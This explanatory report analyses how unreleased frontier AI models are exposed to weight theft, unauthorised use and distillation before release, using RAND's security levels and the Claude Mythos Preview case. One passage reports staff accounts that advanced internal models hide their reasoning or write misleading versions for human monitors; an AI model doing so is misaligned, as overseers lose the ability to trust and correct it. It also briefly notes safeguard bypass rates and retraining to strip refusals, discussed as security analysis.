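# Protecting unreleased frontier AI models between training and public release

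## What is the pre-deployment window, and what can be stolen in it?

A frontier AI model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models over weeks or months, test them, use them internally, and then usually sell access to the public. The pre-deployment window starts when a model in training becomes useful and ends when the public can use it. Some models stay in the window indefinitely because the company never releases them.

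During the pre-deployment window, the model may be more capable than anything on the market, yet it is already accessible to the developer's staff, some contractors, outside testers, selected customers, and sometimes government agencies. Someone who steals it before release gets a model that nobody can buy, rather than an unrestricted copy of one that anyone can rent. This may justify protecting the model more heavily in this period than at other times, but security staff and money are limited, and a developer that uses them on unreleased models has less left for the models it already sells.

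### Weights, checkpoints, API access and distillation

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large web of simple processing units. The strength of each connection between them is set by a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and a frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, identifies them as the asset to guard because they condense everything that went into the model: data, research, and computing that reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model (under half a cent per thousand word fragments at the time) and its architecture, the layout of the network, which may be possible to work out from the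 weights.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's state at some point in training. It may include the extra data needed to resume training from there. Developers save checkpoints throughout a run, partly to recover from crashes and partly to test the model's progress.

With application programming interface (API) access, customers send text to a model on the developer's servers and get text back. The weights stay on those servers, so the developer can log requests, filter them and cut a user off. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, noted in its study of open models that use and misuse are harder to monitor when the weights are widely available.

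Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which fine-tuned its model V3 on reasoning produced by its model R1. The fine-tuning reportedly cost about $10,000, not counting V3's original training. An outsider can attempt distillation through an API because it requires only the teacher's outputs. The student acquires some of the teacher's abilities but not its weights.

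### One model, from pretraining to release

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic built in early 2026, is a convenient model to follow because Anthropic published a long system card (an account of how it trained and tested the model) even though the public could not use the model.

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet a usable assistant. Copies of the model's weights are stored in the data centre that runs the training, which may belong to another company because some developers rent their computing from specialised providers. Lisa Thiergart said in the talk *Security* that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their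 own hardware and laptops as well, a habit she expected to fade. Few people use the model at this stage, and they are mostly the researchers and engineers working on the training run.

Post-training turns the base model into something people would want to use. Developers train it further on selected examples, reward good answers, penalise bad ones, test the result and repeat the process. This creates more copies of the model. Anthropic took snapshots of Mythos Preview at various points and also had a "helpful only" version without any safeguards, which it used to assess catastrophic risks. Each of these is a full set of weights, and a thief might well prefer the helpful-only version. More people also interact with the model, because Anthropic engages workers through data-work platforms to compare answers, evaluate safety and attack its models with hostile prompts.

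The next stage is internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Because early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, to make sure that it would not damage the company's own systems. Staff got an early version on 24 February. From that day, the weights had to be on servers that answered employees' requests, and the users grew from one team to a good part of the company. Users may also include AI systems inside the company, which the paper counts among those with privileged access.

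Outsiders then test the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government organisations, to examine its abilities in cyberattacks, manipulation and weapons of mass destruction, as well as the risk of losing control of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes external evaluators who test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Testers can work through the developer's servers without holding a copy of the model, but the version they use may be less restrained than any that customers will get.

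Early access came next, and it was the last stage Mythos Preview reached. In testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners, for defensive security work, under the name Project Glasswing. The company later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Partners could use a hosted model but did not receive a copy of the weights.

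Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the general public. It released a successor in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is available to everyone, with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 is available to a few trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. General release extends access from a vetted list to anyone with an account. It probably also increases the number of copies of the model, since serving the public takes far more machines than serving the staff. Release therefore makes the model less exclusive, which is a reason to guard it most closely beforehand, but it also gives a thief more places to steal it from, which is a reason to guard it most closely afterwards.

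### Where the window begins and ends

Nobody can date the window exactly. Its start is unclear because a model becomes useful before its training ends. The Mythos Preview that staff received in February was an early version, while most of the published evaluations concern the final snapshot. Usefulness also depends on who holds the checkpoint. A half-trained model that would frustrate customers could still save a rival company months of computing if the rival knows how to finish training it.

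The other end of the window is blurred because release comes in steps. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic announced on 1 September 2026, share "identical model weights". Anyone can use the model with the full set of safeguards, and vetted organisations can use it with fewer. By the definition above, the window has closed because the public can use the model, but it has closed only partly for someone who wants its full cyberattack abilities. Because the two products differ only in their safeguards, those safeguards must lie outside the weights, so a thief who copied the weights would get the model without them.

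Companies keep some models internal. In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model that the company had not released solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level. More such cases were reported in 2026. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *AI“奥本海默”时刻* (2026) says that the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with a non-public version of Claude, and that 722 mathematical manuscripts OpenAI published on 6 October came from a GPT model it had never released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that some employees consider certain internal models too powerful ever to release. Stix and colleagues had predicted in 2025 that companies would use a growing number of systems only internally, possibly for the systems' entire service life. They expected the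 motives to be commercial, above all the advantage of keeping the system that is best at AI research to oneself. If a model is never released, a plan to guard it especially well until launch has no end date.

### Three kinds of loss

A headline about a "leaked" or "stolen" model can refer to any of three events, which leave the developer with very different options.

Weight theft is the unauthorized copying of a model's weights, and the developer cannot revoke the stolen copy. The thief can run the model on other machines, where nobody logs the requests, and can retrain it to remove its learned refusals. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had been "irreversibly leaked".

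Unauthorised use means using the model on the developer's own servers without permission, for instance with a stolen password or through a partner's account. The developer can cut off this access as soon as somebody notices. Legitimate customers lost access to Mythos 5 for a time in 2026 while US export controls applied, and Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations once the government approved. A developer can shut out an intruder in the same way, but this does not undo what the intruder has already obtained. If the model can find unknown flaws in operating systems, a few days of use might yield attack tools that keep working after the account is closed, and a large enough set of outputs could be used for distillation. RAND therefore lists distillation among the ways of attacking the confidentiality of weights, even though the attacker never copies the weights themselves.

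Leaked information is anything outsiders learn about a model without being able to run it. It may be trivial. A software developer's blog post, *Claude Mythos* (2026), recounts that an accidental data leak exposed the existence of Mythos Preview nine days before Anthropic confirmed it on 7 April. Readers of that leak learned a name and some plans. Leaked information can also be very valuable if it explains how to build such a model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that stolen weights confer "immediate, deployable capability", whereas a stolen method helps a thief build one model after another, if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A spy who had learned this method before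 publication would have had no model to run, but could have used it to improve every language model trained from then on.

These methods are also harder to secure than weights, which are large files in known places. Participants in the workshop behind that study pointed out that a good idea can leak in a conversation at a party. A thief who has the weights may be able to learn some of the methods behind them, but learning the methods does not produce the weights.

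### RAND's attackers and security levels

People who discuss how well a company guards its model weights mostly use a scale from a 2024 RAND study, which draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The study sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind them. It then defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each by the class of attack it should stop.

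| Level | RAND's wording | Operation it should withstand |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart amateur attempts" | OC1: one person with some security expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" | OC2: one capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" | OC3: ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access |
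| SL4 | "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" | OC4: 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" | OC5: 1,000 specialists, years of work, up to $1 billion, with skills years ahead of public knowledge |

RAND says that SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop their attackers, but says only that one could plausibly claim the same of SL5, which it judged in 2024 to be not yet achievable. Some of the experts thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, while others thought that the measures RAND lists for SL3 would be enough against any attacker. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. A developer with a valuable model should therefore expect OC4 operations, and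 may or may not attract an OC5 operation.

Researchers still use the scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted it unchanged in July 2026 and built a parallel one for methods. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues set out to turn the original scale's highest level into a working standard for data centres. Where companies stand on the scale is mostly a matter of estimates.

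For unreleased models, the important distinction is between SL2 and SL3. RAND excluded insiders from the threats that SL2 should withstand, but called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Before release, almost everyone with access to a model is an insider or someone the company has invited. A company at SL2 may therefore keep out an opportunistic hacker but have little to stop an employee with a grievance.

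At SL5, the top of the scale, the weights should be kept on a network with no connection to the outside world, "except for production use". RAND thought that serving customers at that level would take further research. A model without customers could in principle be isolated this way immediately, but the developer's own staff want to use it too, and each convenience they get adds another connection to the machines that hold the weights.

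## How long does the window last, and how far ahead are the models in it?

Developers announce when a model goes on sale but rarely say when it first became useful, so outsiders have to estimate the length of the pre-deployment window from scattered clues. For each of six models, the table compares the date of the earliest sign of the model with the date the public could first use it.

| Model | First known existence or use | Public release | Gap |
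|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022, when OpenAI recruited outside testers | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Training, between about January and April 2024 | 20 June 2024; new version on 22 October 2024 | 2 to 9 months |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 20 December 2024, when OpenAI presented it | 16 April 2025 | Almost 4 months |
| OpenAI's mathematics-olympiad model | July 2025 | Still months away on 28 August 2025 | Several months at least |
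| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026, when staff got an early version | None; its successor Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 | No end; 3½ months to Fable 5 |
| OpenAI's GPT model behind the 2026 mathematics manuscripts | 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published the results | Still unreleased on 24 November 2026 | 7 weeks at least |

Most of these gaps are minimums. OpenAI must have had a working GPT-4 before it looked for testers, and a working o3 before it presented the model. The release dates for GPT-4, Sonnet and o3 come from the model database of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. For the olympiad model there is only a contemporary account, *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025), which stated in late August 2025 that OpenAI would not release the model for months. OpenAI had launched its flagship GPT-5 earlier that month while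 holding back this model, which had achieved gold-medal performance in mathematics.

The range for Sonnet is wide because the evidence is vague. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that Sonnet's training had taken place nine to twelve months earlier. By then Anthropic had released two versions, both called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one about seven months earlier and the other about three. Depending on which version Amodei meant and which end of his estimate is right, Anthropic had the model for two, five, six or nine months before releasing it. Amodei also did not specify whether "training" meant pretraining alone or the later stages too. If he meant pretraining alone, GPT-4 is a fair comparison, since its pretraining ended about seven months before release.

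Amodei's remark came up in an online argument about whether windows were getting longer. One participant assumed there was a trend towards long internal-only periods. Another replied that the trend so far looked flat or even downward, citing Sonnet and GPT-4. Delaney and Acharya later forecast a trend towards long internal-only periods, for much the same commercial reason that Stix and colleagues had given.

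The later cases do not settle the argument. Among released models, none in the table clearly had a longer window than GPT-4. Some models are now never released, which is a clearer change, and an average over released models would miss them. Frequent releases are also weak evidence of short windows, because a company can prepare several models at once.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a developer deciding against general release. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains the decision from inside Anthropic. The company regarded Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. It expected other developers' models to gain the same ability before long, and malicious users to gain it through those models. Anthropic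 gave the model only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing, hoping they could find and repair flaws first. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

The purpose was therefore to gain time, and Anthropic considered that time over by 29 September 2026. The Chinese company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) had by then published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with strong abilities of the same kind. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in showing that its own safeguards are better. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also thought GLM-5.3 important enough to assess, and published its findings on 17 September, 163 days after Mythos Preview was announced.

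Tests from summer 2026 do not support some observers' view that the head start had ended much earlier. Uren (2026) argued on 26 June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that freely downloadable models had already closed the gap. But CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, probably the best open model for cyberattacks when it came out in June, was "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found it level with closed models from February at best. Uren's argument looks much stronger after GLM-5.3.

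Withholding Mythos Preview also did not keep similar abilities off the market. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to customers on 23 April, sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts both models among the largest jumps in cyber ability that the institute has observed. On a cybersecurity index that Epoch AI built from about fifteen benchmarks, however, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval of three to thirteen months), while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

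### Calendar time and capability lead

How far ahead unreleased models are depends on how fast models are improving as well as on how long the window lasts. The participant who doubted that windows were lengthening also said that, even if delays stay the same, the gap between what companies have and what the public has could grow a lot once AI speeds up AI research.

Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, give a rough idea of the size of the effect. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scores 158, so OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain eight points. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, scores 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Its successor, Fable 5.2, had scored 174 by 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*),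 so Anthropic gained eight points in ten weeks at most.

At OpenAI's earlier pace, a company that held a model back for seven months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, would be almost seven points ahead of its own public product. At Anthropic's pace in autumn 2026, it would gain the same lead in two months, so even a window that short could matter. Two pairs of models are weak evidence for a rate, and some of the second gain was catching up, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra already scored above 166 in October. Still, Bogaart and her co-authors note that Fable 5.2 scored higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted.

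### The models that are unreleased now

No developer publishes index scores for its unreleased models, so the evidence about them is mostly testimony. Mills's Axios report of 24 November 2026 gives the fullest account. Her sources, who include people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, describe unreleased models at both companies as "far more powerful" than the public ones. They mention rapid advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research. They also say that these advances have made the models difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for human monitors.

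The report describes a debate at both companies over whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Some people want to go further and stop training new ones, while others think the control problems are fixable. One option under discussion is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and give customers narrower products built on them, such as tools for science or business.

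In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow more security work. In the replies Mills reports, neither company disputed that the unreleased models are much stronger.

This evidence is limited because the sources are anonymous, worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. However, Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is public, so anyone can compare it with what released models had done. The proof shows a large lead in mathematics, but not how large the lead is in other fields, such as cyberattacks, or how much of it came from the model rather than from the computing power and expert guidance used.

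### How far rivals trail the public models

Analysts have much better measurements of the gap between public models. They usually compare closed models, which stay behind an API, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. A lag of four months means the best open-weight model now performs about as well as the best closed model did four months ago.

The general figures come from Epoch AI and from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026). The cybersecurity figures come from AISI's tests and from Barry's October 2026 analysis, which Epoch AI published as *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

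| Source and field | Trailing models | Lag | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general | Best Chinese models behind US models | 7 months on average since 2023 (range 4 to 14) | Data to December 2025 |
| Epoch AI, general | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average; 6 on a stricter test | May 2026 |
| Raschka, general | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight leader (Chinese) | 93 days | 3 December 2026 |
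| Raschka, general | Amazon Ergo, the US open-weight leader | 177 days | 3 December 2026 |
| AISI, cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (Chinese) | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 |
| Barry, cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |

Raschka's method is the simplest. He takes an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on a common scale, and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores 337, which Fable 5.1 reached on 1 September. Ergo scores 323, which Fable 5 reached on 9 June. The lag is the time since that day, so it grows daily until someone releases a better open model. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November and 93 days by 3 December.

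Epoch AI averages over this rise and fall. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its analysts took the best open-weight model on their index and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Index scores are uncertain, so they recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. They counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This lenient rule gave an average lag of four months. The lag rose to six months when they required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

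When comparing countries, Epoch AI treated models within one point of each other as equal. The longest lag was the fourteen months Chinese developers needed to pass GPT-4. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading US ones are closed, so comparing the countries largely amounts to comparing open and closed models. The seven-month average is also old. By Raschka's figures, the leading Chinese open-weight model is about three months closer to the frontier than the leading American open-weight model.

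In its own tests, AISI gave each model 70 short cybersecurity tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also put the models in a simulated company network where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. Through most of 2025, it had measured lags of six to ten months.

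In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, although neither completed AISI's hardest network. Anthropic had introduced Mythos 5 in June, and the general public cannot use it in full, but five months later anyone could download a model that matched it on these tests.

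How far behind a rival appears depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks from about May 2026, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. This is probably because developers of open models tune them more aggressively to the public tests, an explanation Epoch AI also gives. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly. On other tests, the lag looks almost negligible. On 23 October, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, cited a different Artificial Analysis score that placed Kimi above Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5.

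### Why these figures miss the internal lead

All of these methods count from the date when the public, or at least a group of outside partners, can use the leading model. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low because the leading companies do not always release their best work. For Mythos Preview, 163 days passed between Anthropic's announcement and CAISI's publication of its assessment of GLM-5.3. Anthropic's staff had been using the model for 42 days before the announcement, so the company's own head start was 205 days, or nearly seven months.

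Rivals also have unreleased models, so adding the length of the window to the public lag overstates their distance from the frontier. Moonshot had Kimi K3.1 Pro running on its own servers before it sold access on 23 October, and it published the weights twelve days after that. If Moonshot and Anthropic hold their models back for equally long, the two delays cancel out, and the public lag is a fair estimate of the distance between each company's best models. If American companies keep their strongest models internal while Chinese companies continue to publish theirs, the public figures will increasingly understate that distance. The accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI staff suggest that this may already be happening, but outsiders cannot measure it without scores for the unreleased models.

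## Why might a model be worth more to a thief before its release?

The marginal value of stealing a model is what its weights let the thief do beyond what the thief's best alternative allows at the same date. That alternative might be the thief's own model, a model that anyone can download or, for many purposes, an ordinary API account. Alternatives keep improving, while stolen weights stay the same unless the thief trains them further, so the marginal value shrinks after the theft and reaches zero once the best alternative catches up.

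Distillation is one way the alternatives to theft improve. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) describes how Chinese developers make faster gains by distilling American models. A 2026 report on automated AI research from IFP, a policy institute, puts the American lead over China at about eight months and cites an industry estimate that countering this distillation could add about seven more. If that is right, a developer that stops distillation also gives thieves more reason to steal its weights, because their alternative is worse.

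### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a company's new model is G = 2 months ahead of the public models when the pre-release window opens, and that the company releases it two months later. The best model the thief could use without stealing trails the public models by L = 3 months, so it will match the new model G + L = 5 months after the window opens. A thief who takes the weights t months after the window opens, and can use them at once, has an advantage for G + L − t months, or no advantage if that is zero or less.

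| Time of theft | t | Advantage over the best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the window | 0 | 5 months |
| Release day | 2 | 3 months |
| Three months after release | 5 | None |

Release removes two of the five months. The other three come from the thief's lag behind the public models and run out gradually after release. IFP estimates that China is eight months behind. A thief that far behind gains ten months by stealing the model at the start of the window and eight by stealing it on release day. Early theft therefore matters proportionally more to a thief who is close behind. If renting the public model would serve the thief just as well, L is zero and all of the value comes from the window before release.

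These calculations measure the thief's lead in months but leave out how the thief uses it. A one-month lead in cyberattacks may do more damage than a one-year lead in translation.

### Can a follower steal its way to the front?

Delaney and Acharya argued in August 2025 that, to reach the front, a country close behind the leaders in AI would have to steal internal models "hot off the GPU racks" (GPUs are the chips that train them) rather than wait for them to go on sale. They also thought stealing could be far more attractive than building. The cost of frontier training runs was approaching $1 billion, and the runs needed chips that US export controls aim to keep from rivals.

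The worked example supports this point. A thief who steals the model on release day gets a model three months ahead of what it would otherwise have, but no better than the one available to every paying customer, and behind the developer's if the next model is already running internally. However, stealing the model early gives the thief the lead only until the developer finishes that next model. The thief must then steal again or build a successor to regain it. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post by Banerjee, suggests that a thief might get only one chance, because companies would tighten their security in response. A thief who expects only one chance has a reason to wait for an especially valuable model instead of taking the first one within reach.

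Many thieves do not care about having the most advanced model. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes the frontier, which keeps moving, from a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid. A group that wants a fixed capability loses nothing when the developer builds something better. It loses its advantage when everyone else can get the same capability cheaply. Toner writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

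### Military use and "take and transfer"

Covino and Delaney made a related case earlier in 2025 in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article for The Cipher Brief. They called the theft of internal models the real risk to American interests. They expected the Chinese military to use stolen models because it already used open American ones. They also expected stolen models to strengthen Chinese hacking of US infrastructure by helping to write malware that escapes detection or to find unknown flaws.

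The article also describes a commercial use, "take and transfer", in which the thief distils the stolen model into smaller ones and sells access to them at low prices. Smaller models need fewer chips, so export controls hinder the thief less. American companies also lose customers to products that draw on their own research. DeepSeek had already shown with R1 that the transfer step works.

Later evidence supports the military part of the argument. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, a review of dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026, found that military and public-security applications are using models built partly by distilling Western ones. But the review also shows how much a rival can get without stealing weights. A theft before release would add a stronger teacher model, and nobody could cut off the rival's access to it. It is uncertain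 how much a small student model would gain, since IFP notes that a student benefits less the smaller it is compared with its teacher.

### A capability that no rival has

Being the only outsider with a capability is most useful for hacking and espionage, where the thief gains from an ability its targets lack, and less useful in business. Banerjee argues that a thief such as Russia could not profit by selling public access to a stolen model, because it has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices. An unreleased model might be an exception, but Banerjee expects the developer would then release its best model and undercut the thief. Selling the weights to another government might bring in over $100 million, though he doubts it would if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind.

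The argument also assumes that the unreleased model can do something other models cannot. The security expert Bruce Schneier disputed this for Mythos Preview in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), calling it "just not true" that the model was better than others at finding software vulnerabilities. If he was right, a thief would have gained little by stealing it.

Most of the evidence is against Schneier. According to Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated cyberattacks. The security company XBOW called it a "significant step up over all existing models" on the company's own test. Mozilla, testing Mythos Preview, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic chose which results to report, but other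 organisations produced them. Anthropic concedes part of Schneier's point in the same update, saying that many public models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities. But it considered Mythos Preview better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at turning flaws into working attacks, and a thief would want the model mainly for those abilities.

### Defenders who have not yet prepared

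Toner calls the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can use the new model to find and repair flaws. Toner also suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure and planning how to recover from large attacks. Delaney and Acharya proposed using the pre-deployment window in the same way, by giving security companies early access. A thief who steals the model at the start of that window gets the capability before defenders have had time to prepare, and they may not know about the theft.

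Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to use the window this way. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's count of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities found between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. Across both counts, more than 33,000 flaws were rated critical or high severity. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

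A software flaw remains exploitable until its maintainers patch it and users install the patch. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75 of them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, who are often volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes to the ledger since early September.

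These figures understate what defenders have achieved. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it misses what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. Anthropic says the ledger also misses some open-source patches because maintainers do not announce them. Still, nobody has published a total of completed repairs, and the open-source record suggests that many serious flaws remain unpatched for months after discovery. A thief's advantage over unprepared defenders therefore shrinks gradually as they install patches, and much of it may outlast the window.

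Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue in *Beyond Glasswing* that the head start from early access to a model is wasted unless somebody also decides which defenders need help first, builds tools they can use and gets those tools to them. The first Glasswing partners were mostly large American companies with strong security teams. Hospitals, water utilities and ports have few specialists and old equipment, and many cannot install a new tool without disrupting their work. A thief with an unreleased model would probably find these organizations as exposed on release day as when early access began.

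Actual attacks have been rarer than these numbers might suggest. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that US adults were no more likely to experience cyber incidents in September 2026 than in June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. These findings offer some reassurance about public models with safeguards, but little about stolen copies, which may lack them.

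### Faster AI research

Banerjee thinks the best reason to steal an unreleased model is to speed up AI research. In his example, a future OpenAI model makes the company's research five times faster, and a lagging country that steals the model gets the same speedup.

A thief that uses a stolen model to speed up research keeps the extra progress after its alternative has caught up, whereas a lead in hacking ends at that point. If the model multiplies the speed of research by m and the thief uses it for T months, the thief gets (m − 1) × T months of extra progress. In the worked example, a model that doubles the speed of research would give the thief five extra months of progress if stolen at the start of the window and three if stolen on release day.

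The formula gives an upper limit because research also needs chips for experiments. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times China's computing power for AI. The developer also uses the model, so the theft may stop the thief from falling further behind without putting it ahead. Delaney and Acharya feared, however, that China's greater energy supply and willingness to build on a large scale could turn a stolen AI researcher into a lasting lead.

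Nobody outside the companies knows how large m is for today's unreleased models. According to IFP, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic estimate that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028, while the research organisation METR predicts in a simple forecast that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. In one Anthropic experiment on an open safety problem, the company's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in about the same number of days. In August 2026 it was less clear whether AI's contribution to research was speeding up AI progress overall. Anthropic's benchmarks showed a steeper trend after the Mythos models. Epoch AI's did not, although Fable 5.2 later scored above Epoch's trend.

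If the developer never releases the model, a thief will have no later chance to copy it from the servers that handle public traffic, and won't be able to rent an account to use it instead.

### Versions without refusals

Before a model's release, a thief may find a helpful-only version to copy. A test reported by The Hacker News gives an idea of how much difference safeguards make. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark with different levels of safeguards. For ordinary users, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. For vetted defenders at the most restricted level, they blocked 46 tasks. For users with permission to carry out test attacks, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards.

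So on this test, an ordinary customer could complete no tasks with the model, while a thief could complete 34. But Opus 5.5 is already on sale, and a thief who stole its weights today could gain just as much by retraining the model to remove its refusals. Stealing a helpful-only version saves the thief that work and the risk of damaging the model. This is a much weaker reason to steal early than the lack of rivals or the effect on research.

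### Can a thief use an early copy?

An early checkpoint may be worth less to a thief because it is unfinished. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. A thief with only the base model would have had none of that improvement. But a thief can wait for a later checkpoint, and a model that staff already rely on for their daily work is finished enough to steal. A thief with a good team could also do the post-training itself. The OpenAI case suggests that such a thief need not hurry, since the base model was still useful to OpenAI long after GPT-4o went on sale.

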